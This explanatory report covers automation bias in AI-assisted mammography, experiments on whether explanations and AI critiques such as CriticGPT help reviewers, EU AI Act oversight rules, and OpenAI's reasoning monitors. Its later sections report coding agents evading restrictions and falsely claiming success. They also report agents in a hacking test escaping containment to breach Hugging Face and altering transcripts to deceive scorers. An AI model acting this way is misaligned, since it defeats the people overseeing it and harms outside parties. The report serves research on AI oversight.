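| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean unnecessary tests. The experiment probably overstates the danger to patients, because nobody's health depended on the answers and a radiologist who was one step off on the scale counted as wrong even if the patient's care would have been the same.

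*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, found a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group was small, but unlike Dratsch's experiment, this one compared the same readers on the same scans.

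People can also become more confident without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained any change they made after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, but the main reason they gave for changing only their confidence was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A resident who defers to the AI in this way might appear to be an independent second check while adding very little.

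Nothing similar showed up in MASAI, where the false-positive rate stayed at 1.5% and interval cancers did not rise. Its radiologists were mostly experienced, and the software gave them far more good advice than bad. Lång and colleagues still warn that people may rely on the software too much as they get used to it.

Screening programmes have mainly tried to limit automation bias by controlling when radiologists see the software's output. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgement. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used AI as an independent third reader whose results the radiologists could not see, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. Delaying the alert is a sensible precaution, but neither MASAI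 nor PRAIM compared early alerts with late ones, so they cannot show how much the delay helps. Researchers have also tested in the laboratory whether explanations help people resist bad advice.

### Signals that radiologists cannot see

Some cancers show no sign on a mammogram that a radiologist can see, so a tool that imitates radiologists can't find them either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in the mammograms of 82 of the women.

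*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that used AI to select high-risk women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Radiologists did not have to understand why the software chose these women, because doctors could read the MRI scans themselves.

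A high score can also be right when the mark is in the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* compared AI marks on 46 earlier examinations with the places where cancers later appeared. The software had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. If it was responding to general signs of risk in those 11 women, the score may still have been useful. But a radiologist who examined the marked spot and found nothing could reasonably have dismissed the alert and missed the cancer.

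Networks can detect other things that people cannot, including some that doctors would not want them to use. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could infer a patient's recorded race from medical images, which human experts could not do. The networks' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. Obvious explanations, such as body-mass index (AUROC 0.55 alone) and breast density (0.61 alone), did not account for this, and the researchers could not trace the signal to any one part of the image. If a hospital has missed disease more often in one group of patients, a network trained on its records could learn to repeat the error. A doctor could not notice this by looking at the images, so the hospital would have to compare error rates between groups.

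A network may also learn something that has nothing to do with the patient's body. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the networks relied partly on irrelevant features, such as text markers at the edge of the image and the patient's position. The X-rays of COVID-19 patients often came from different collections than the others, so any trace of an image's source helped the network classify it correctly. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The networks did well on more images from the same sources but much worse on images from new hospitals.

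### When outcomes can validate a score

Researchers can test a score against outcomes without knowing what the network is responding to, by counting how many women with that score have cancer. In MASAI's early results, 208 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10 had a cancer found at screening. If the next 1,000 women with that score are similar, radiologists should find cancer in about 72 of them. Developers who monitor AI systems for deception can seldom make such a count, because they have no test like a biopsy to establish whether a particular answer was a lie.

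The count applies only while the patients, equipment and local routines resemble those it was based on. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 90% of its patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, and the machine prints a letter in the corner of each image. A network that responds only to the letter would have 90% coverage and a 10% false-positive rate. Tests on another 10,000 patients at the same hospital would confirm both figures. At a second hospital, which uses the portable machine for half of its patients whether or not they have pneumonia, both figures would be 50%, which is no better than chance.

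Data from the second hospital would reveal the problem, though more data from the first never would. Examining what the network was using might also reveal it, since any radiologist would know that the letter was irrelevant. DeGrave and colleagues tested the COVID-19 networks on images from elsewhere and also used techniques that highlight the parts of an image that affect the result. Legibility can therefore be useful even for a tool that people intend to judge by its outcomes.

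In a less drastic failure, the score still ranks patients well but the threshold is wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up, the system had 54.1% coverage, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its false-positive rate was a little higher, at 5.7% against 4.8%. The researchers found no systematic differences between demographic groups. They then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

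A hospital can notice a misplaced threshold within days by counting alerts, for example if the software flags 9% of women instead of the expected 5%. But when a shortcut stops working, the number of alerts may stay the same. The hospital would then need biopsy results to discover that the alerts were wrong, and years of follow-up to find the cancers the software missed. By then, the hospital may be using different software. Vara's makers updated its AI models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM, while Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn what happened to the women whose alerts radiologists rejected.

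## Whether explanations and written critiques help people catch errors

Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong advice. An obvious remedy is to show people the reasons behind advice so that they can reject it when the reasons are bad. Much of the case for monitors that imitate humans depends on whether this works. Researchers have tested it on apartment prices, product reviews, puzzles and computer code. The results are mostly discouraging, but they follow a pattern that helps predict when alerts that people can understand are worth having.

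### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

Explanations seemed to help people in earlier experiments, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, and they would have scored higher still by leaving the decisions to the AI.

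Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words in the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions.

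On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw highlighted words supporting its answer. The one-point difference could easily be chance, and explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Two effects roughly cancelled out in these averages. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions it lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by one percentage point on the 84% of reviews that the AI gets right and lower it by five points on the 16% that it gets wrong. The gain is 0.84 points and the loss is 0.80, so overall accuracy barely changes, even though people are noticeably worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

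Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones that people working alone seldom made. Participants saw the right answer after every question, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes led them to rely on it less. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among 409 written descriptions of how participants used the AI, 17 mentioned doing this and 29 mentioned using the explanations to skim the text.

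A view of the whole model might be more useful than an explanation of one answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a simple formula. The shorter of two versions added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The longer one used eight features of the flat. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced.

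Both versions valued extra bathrooms highly even in a one-bedroom flat, a flaw that anyone could in principle have seen. For an invented 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the short formula gave 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or about $1.5 million. People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the price it would produce. But people who saw either formula were worse at correcting its errors than people who saw only the output. In the first experiment, their estimates for this flat stayed closer to the inflated price. The published statistics imply a small gap of roughly $37,000, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

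Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the flat, and two later results support this. When people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those who saw the formula did no worse than the others. When a message pointed out that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, estimates improved and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

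The formula still helped the researchers, who had read it to work out which flats it would overprice. Similarly, a developer with days to study a monitor may gain more from seeing how it works than a reviewer with a few minutes to decide on one alert.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a more hopeful account of these failures in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a whole review to check a highlighted phrase could judge the review themselves with little extra effort.

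A small model with invented numbers shows how this choice works. Let V be what a right answer is worth to the reviewer, and e the chance that the AI is wrong. Let s be the effort of solving the task alone, and c the effort of checking the explanation. For simplicity, assume that solving and checking always give the right result. The three options are then worth, on average:

- accepting the AI's answer: (1 − e)V
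- solving the task alone: V − s
- checking the explanation, then solving the task if the check exposes a mistake: V − c − es

The table uses an AI that is wrong 20% of the time.

| Situation | V | s | c | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | **9.5** | 9.4 |
| Hard task, explanation hard to follow | 10 | 5 | 3 | **8** | 5 | 6 |
| Hard task, explanation easy to follow | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | **8.5** |
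| Hard task, explanation hard to follow, more at stake | 50 | 5 | 3 | 40 | 45 | **46** |

On the easy task, the explanation adds nothing because the reviewer can do the work themselves. On the hard task, it prevents blind acceptance only if it is easy to check or if the reviewer has more to lose from a mistake. In general, checking is better than accepting when c is less than e(V − s). For the hard task with V at 10, that limit is one point. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, the limit would be 0.1 points, and the reviewer would stop checking even the explanation that is easy to check. As a tool improves, its explanations must become easier to check, or people will stop looking for the mistakes that remain.

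Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by having 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI. The AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, the path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In 50-by-50 mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

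Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path to the exit is a complete proof that anyone can check by following it. A monitor that quotes "This should skip all tests" comes close, since a programmer can find the line and check what the code does. A paragraph about why an agent's plan seems deceptive is much more like the written directions, because a reviewer may have to read most of the transcript to judge it.

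Designers can also try to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well participants identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI was wrong.

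| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Advice after a choice, a wait or a click | 27% | 48% |

Holding back the advice more than tripled the share of right answers, but people would have done much better on these questions with no advice. Across all the questions, people with advice picked the right ingredient 56% or 57% of the time, depending on whether they saw the advice immediately, compared with 42% for people without advice. The three ways of holding back the advice did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a pause. It still gives some support to the delayed alerts in the German screening study.

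Participants considered the held-back designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking clearly benefited when the AI was wrong. All these experiments used online workers with little at stake. Professional reviewers might check more carefully, or less carefully at the end of a shift with several hundred alerts.

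### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Checking an explanation is a poor way to check a model if the explanation does not describe what the model did. For image software, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of these maps. One replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers. If the map looks the same afterwards, it cannot be describing what the model learned. The other test trains a model on random labels, so there is no real connection between images and labels for it to learn.

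Some explanation methods produced nearly the same maps whatever the researchers did to the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed the researchers' tests. In its example, a network trained on random labels could only guess, but many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar failure, in which one method's maps of a bird picture still showed the bird's outline however many layers of the network were randomised. The method multiplies each pixel's influence on the output by the pixel's value. Random weights turn the influences into something like noise, but multiplying that noise by the picture can still leave the bird visible. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any image without training.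 A person who sees the bird neatly outlined will naturally assume that the network recognised it by its shape.

Researchers still use the weight test, which checks whether a method's maps change when the model's weights are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its own method's maps changed greatly under this test. A map that passes depends on the model, but it may still be wrong about how the model works. Written explanations can also be wrong. For example, Anthropic's activation verbalizer cited a phrase that was not in the text.

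Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black box models is a mistake. An explanation is in effect a second, simpler model of the black box. If the two always agreed, people could use the simpler one instead, and wherever they disagree, the explanation is misleading. For example, if an explanation matches a bail-prediction tool in 90% of cases, one defendant in ten gets a false account of the decision, and nobody can tell which one. Rudin concludes that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, they can't know whether they needed a black box.

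The main objection to interpretable models is that they may not be accurate enough when the evidence is an image or a long text. A points score works well when each input already means something, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a 200-page transcript shows an agent deceiving its user. In breast screening, software that marked features radiologists could name achieved much less than later networks that learned from biopsies. Rudin thinks interpretable models could replace some black boxes in computer vision too, so the dispute is partly about what further research could achieve.

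Even a model that is interpretable by design may not help the people who use it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and people made more mistakes as the number of operations grew. The price formula in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments was about as interpretable as a model can be, yet seeing it made people slower to doubt a one-bedroom flat priced at $1.5 million.

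### CriticGPT and later code reviewers

A written critique avoids part of this problem because it makes claims about the material under review. A programmer can check whether line 12 has a bug without knowing why the model flagged it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 built at OpenAI to review code. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on each.

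To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained another model to predict such ratings and used its predictions to reward CriticGPT. CriticGPT therefore learned to write critiques that human reviewers considered good, but the reviewers knew about at least one real bug when they judged them. Versions trained without hidden bugs did much worse, probably because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

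In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", could pass the check, which a programmer can confirm in seconds. The same review also flagged that the code opened files only for reading, though little in the request suggested this was a problem, so a reader had to separate the serious issue from the trivial one.

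McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that had been deliberately hidden in the code. Other contractors, who did not know where each critique came from, preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs that a person had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The results on hidden bugs probably overstate CriticGPT's ability, since it was trained mainly on bugs of that kind.

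CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some raters may also have accepted a bad critique, as people accepted bad explanations in Bansal's experiments.

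CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique that makes more points is more likely to include the real bug, but also to include a false one. OpenAI therefore added a setting that favours longer or shorter critiques, much as an operator chooses a monitor's threshold. In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

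Critiques did not help with bugs that the critic could not find. In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model made no significant difference.

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers that scored each program on whether someone had tampered with it. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the hidden bug about 54% of the time. A score and a written review can evidently fail on different cases, which favors using both.

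CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not open other files. OpenAI later judged it unsuitable for practical use and built a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code. Developers can tell this reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems or as many as it can find. With codebase search and code execution, GPT-5.1-Codex found a larger share of the real bugs than GPT-5, and a larger share of its comments were correct. Running code could also make review easier for people, because a programmer can check a test that fails in front of them much more easily than an argument that it would fail.

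### Whether people and AI do better together

Human reviewers made CriticGPT's critiques more accurate, but across many tasks, people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. If the better partner averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the pair would average 77.7. Pairs did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. One likely reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can more easily tell when it is wrong.

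Generative AI has not changed this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

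Experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. This fits Bansal's findings, because explanations that persuade people to follow a mostly accurate AI would raise people's scores whether or not they help people catch its mistakes. Experiments that gave people and the AI different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. These patterns are exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work.

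A person may need to stay involved even if that lowers accuracy on average. A company that monitors its own AI agents for deception cannot hand the monitoring to an agent just because that agent scores well on ordinary tests, since a deceptive agent might score well too. In some fields, the law also requires human oversight.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article explicitly names. A monitor that an AI company runs on its own coding agents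 would usually not count as high-risk.

The Article does not specify how to keep people aware of automation bias or whether an explanation is enough. The warning that worked in the flat-price experiments was about one particular flat and appeared next to it. General training about automation bias is a much weaker prompt, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This resembles double reading in breast screening, but both people may lean towards the same mistake if they see the system's answer before they compare the faces themselves.

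The Act originally set these requirements to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

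## OpenAI's monitors that read a model's written reasoning

CriticGPT could comment only on finished code, so its critiques showed a programmer what was wrong but not whether the model that wrote the code had made a mistake or taken a shortcut on purpose. A model's chain of thought sometimes shows which, and OpenAI has built much of its monitoring of AI agents around reading it. In 2026, however, the company found that its newest model's reasoning was becoming less revealing.

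### Why reasoning might reveal intent

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a harmful plan to show up in a model's chain of thought. On hard tasks, the model needs to write out its reasoning as working memory. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write down what it is doing, even though it doesn't need to. This tendency is the weaker protection because it can fade without the model losing any ability. A model would probably need a lot of planning to copy itself off a company's servers unnoticed, but it needs almost none to falsely tell a user that a task is finished, so the intent to do that may show up only because of the tendency.

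The usual way of training reasoning models also helps monitoring, because developers mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. A model that has learned to keep bad intentions out of its answers has therefore had less pressure to keep them out of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before they misbehaved.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of monitoring coding agents like the one that switched off its unit tests. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only their actions. This is unsurprising, because an edit to a test file can be a legitimate fix or a cheat, and the edit alone may not show which.

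If developers penalise a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning, it may learn to hide them. Training against a monitor carries this risk whichever signal the monitor uses. Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, therefore argue that developers should take care to keep reasoning readable.

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so rewarding answers that look good can change the reasoning too. A company that shows the reasoning to its users may also come under pressure to make it look safe. The researchers want developers to measure how informative the reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if the reasoning became less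 informative during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

They allow that some kinds of training on the reasoning might make models much safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of visibility in return. OpenAI has since said that it aims to avoid strong direct training pressure on reasoning. It has promised to publish measurements with its new reasoning models for as long as the reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy.

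### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

Those measurements come from a set of tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues developed at OpenAI and described in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular fact about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

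To score a monitor's verdicts, researchers need to check them without relying on the model's written reasoning. Guan and colleagues found three ways to do this.

- An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, researchers add a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then picks D much more often, the note must have influenced it, and a monitor should find signs of this. A more realistic version adds a patient's own guess to a list of symptoms.
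- A process test uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One physics question asks for the speed of a short-lived particle, and experts identified three combinations of theorems that solve it. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.
- An outcome-property test uses behaviour that researchers can check directly. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's program nevertheless passes every test, the agent must have cheated. The monitor has to work out that it did.

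The score for a monitor is

coverage × (1 − false-positive rate).

A monitor with 90% coverage and a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose this formula because models misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of all cases are bad, 99% of its alerts are real, but if only one case in 100 is bad, half are. The score is 0.98 both times, so it allows a fair comparison between a model that often cheats and one that seldom does. For the same reason, a high score does not show how many false alerts staff would have to read in a real service, where misconduct is rare. Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors on ordinary traffic. They report only an impression that false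 alarms have not been a big problem for similar monitors of OpenAI's own coding agents.

Coverage scores in intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 70.6% of the answers that match it. A monitor that attributes at least 70.6% of the matching answers to the hint scores 1 for coverage, and one that attributes 60% scores 0.60 / 0.706, or 0.85.

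This rule is lenient. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among four options, it would match the hint 85% of the time. The hint would have caused 94% of those matches. A monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still receive a perfect score.

In these tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, so developers could choose a smaller model that reasons at length over a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can be about as capable and its reasoning reveals more, but it needs more computing. Guan and colleagues also found that they could often improve a monitor's verdicts by asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's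 replies.

Monitors missed the most on tasks that the agent could not complete because its tools failed or the question lacked essential information. Some agents claimed success anyway, and their reasoning contained no sign of the lie. This fits the argument about working memory, since such a lie takes no planning. The study could also overstate how easy OpenAI's models are to monitor, because every monitor was an OpenAI model and may find it easier to follow the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

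Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It rose at first and then mostly held steady, though it dipped partway through the second run. In both runs, it tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. The researchers concluded that this kind of training had not harmed monitorability much so far, but two runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

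The researchers also rewarded small models for uninformative reasoning to check whether the tests would detect it. When the reward applied generally, scores fell sharply. When it covered only three topics, scores fell in just one of 13 test environments, so a developer who used only a few tests could easily miss a narrow problem.

### The monitor for OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that it was already running on the coding agents its staff used. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, to review 99.9% of the agents' traffic. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from unusual local set-ups. The monitor had access to all of the agent's inputs and actions, along with the agent's reasoning. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

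The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past other checks, calling copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or trying to upload files to the public internet. After receiving hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one agent began to reply with instructions of its own, including one to delete the folder where a computer keeps its login keys. Written reasoning can make such a strange act easier to interpret, but people may still disagree about what it meant. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, while some outside readers thought it was really trying to make the messages stop.

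OpenAI concluded that its agents were too eager to work around restrictions that stood between them and a user's goal. It found no real case of sabotage, scheming, or deliberate underperformance, though the monitor could have missed such cases. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported independently, as well as some they hadn't reported. But employees only report what they happen to notice, so this is little evidence that the monitor would catch misconduct an agent tried to conceal.

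Some readers objected that a model should not monitor itself, because if GPT-5.4 Thinking turned against its developers, a copy of it might decide not to report the others. The OpenAI researcher who presented the work agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. But the misconduct OpenAI mainly saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it, and the researcher argued that the most capable monitor was on balance the best choice for catching this. OpenAI also ran several monitors over each session, including older models.

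The reply is convincing for the misconduct OpenAI had found, because an agent that cuts corners to finish its own task gains nothing when a monitor ignores another agent's shortcuts. It is less convincing if every copy of the model shares a hidden goal. An older model used as the monitor might lack that goal, but it would also be easier to fool.

Another reader asked whether OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor would probably see it planning, because current models revealed a great deal in their reasoning and seemed unable to control it. OpenAI had also found, in its research on whether models can control their reasoning, that the reasoning was generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might change. The researcher's answer was reasonable in March,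 but OpenAI's next major model largely overcame the inability to control its reasoning.

### The Hugging Face breach

Before that model came out, OpenAI had a serious incident where its monitor was not running. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. The models got out through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day.

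In its technical report, OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's coding sessions, and it has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. OpenAI is assessing its own product in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from training, it found that cheating had increased during the runs that led to the research model.

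An earlier alert also shows that paging the security team might not have been enough. On 27 June, a conventional security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff investigated and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

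The June alert was correct and came two weeks before the breach. The people who read it roughly understood what was happening but did not think it was serious enough to act on. OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also found that many agents looked for ways to change the records that a monitor reads. They did so because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the exercises honestly. Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

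Some succeeded, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained altered results. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations METR saw were small trials like this, but it says it may have missed more sophisticated ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI models to search them, and the search missed at least one case they already knew about.

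OpenAI, however, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. METR says that the transcripts OpenAI gave it contained the altered results, and guesses that an automated scorer, if there had been one, would have been given similar transcripts. Neither report resolves this discrepancy, and until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that a monitor always receives an accurate record of what an agent did.

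The agents' reasoning was more reliable than the record of their actions. METR found that the agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. Many wrote plainly there that they wanted to deceive the scorer. METR suggests one explanation may be that OpenAI does not train on reasoning. If so, the breach is evidence for the policy that Korbak and colleagues recommended, since the policy left investigators with an honest account of the deception.

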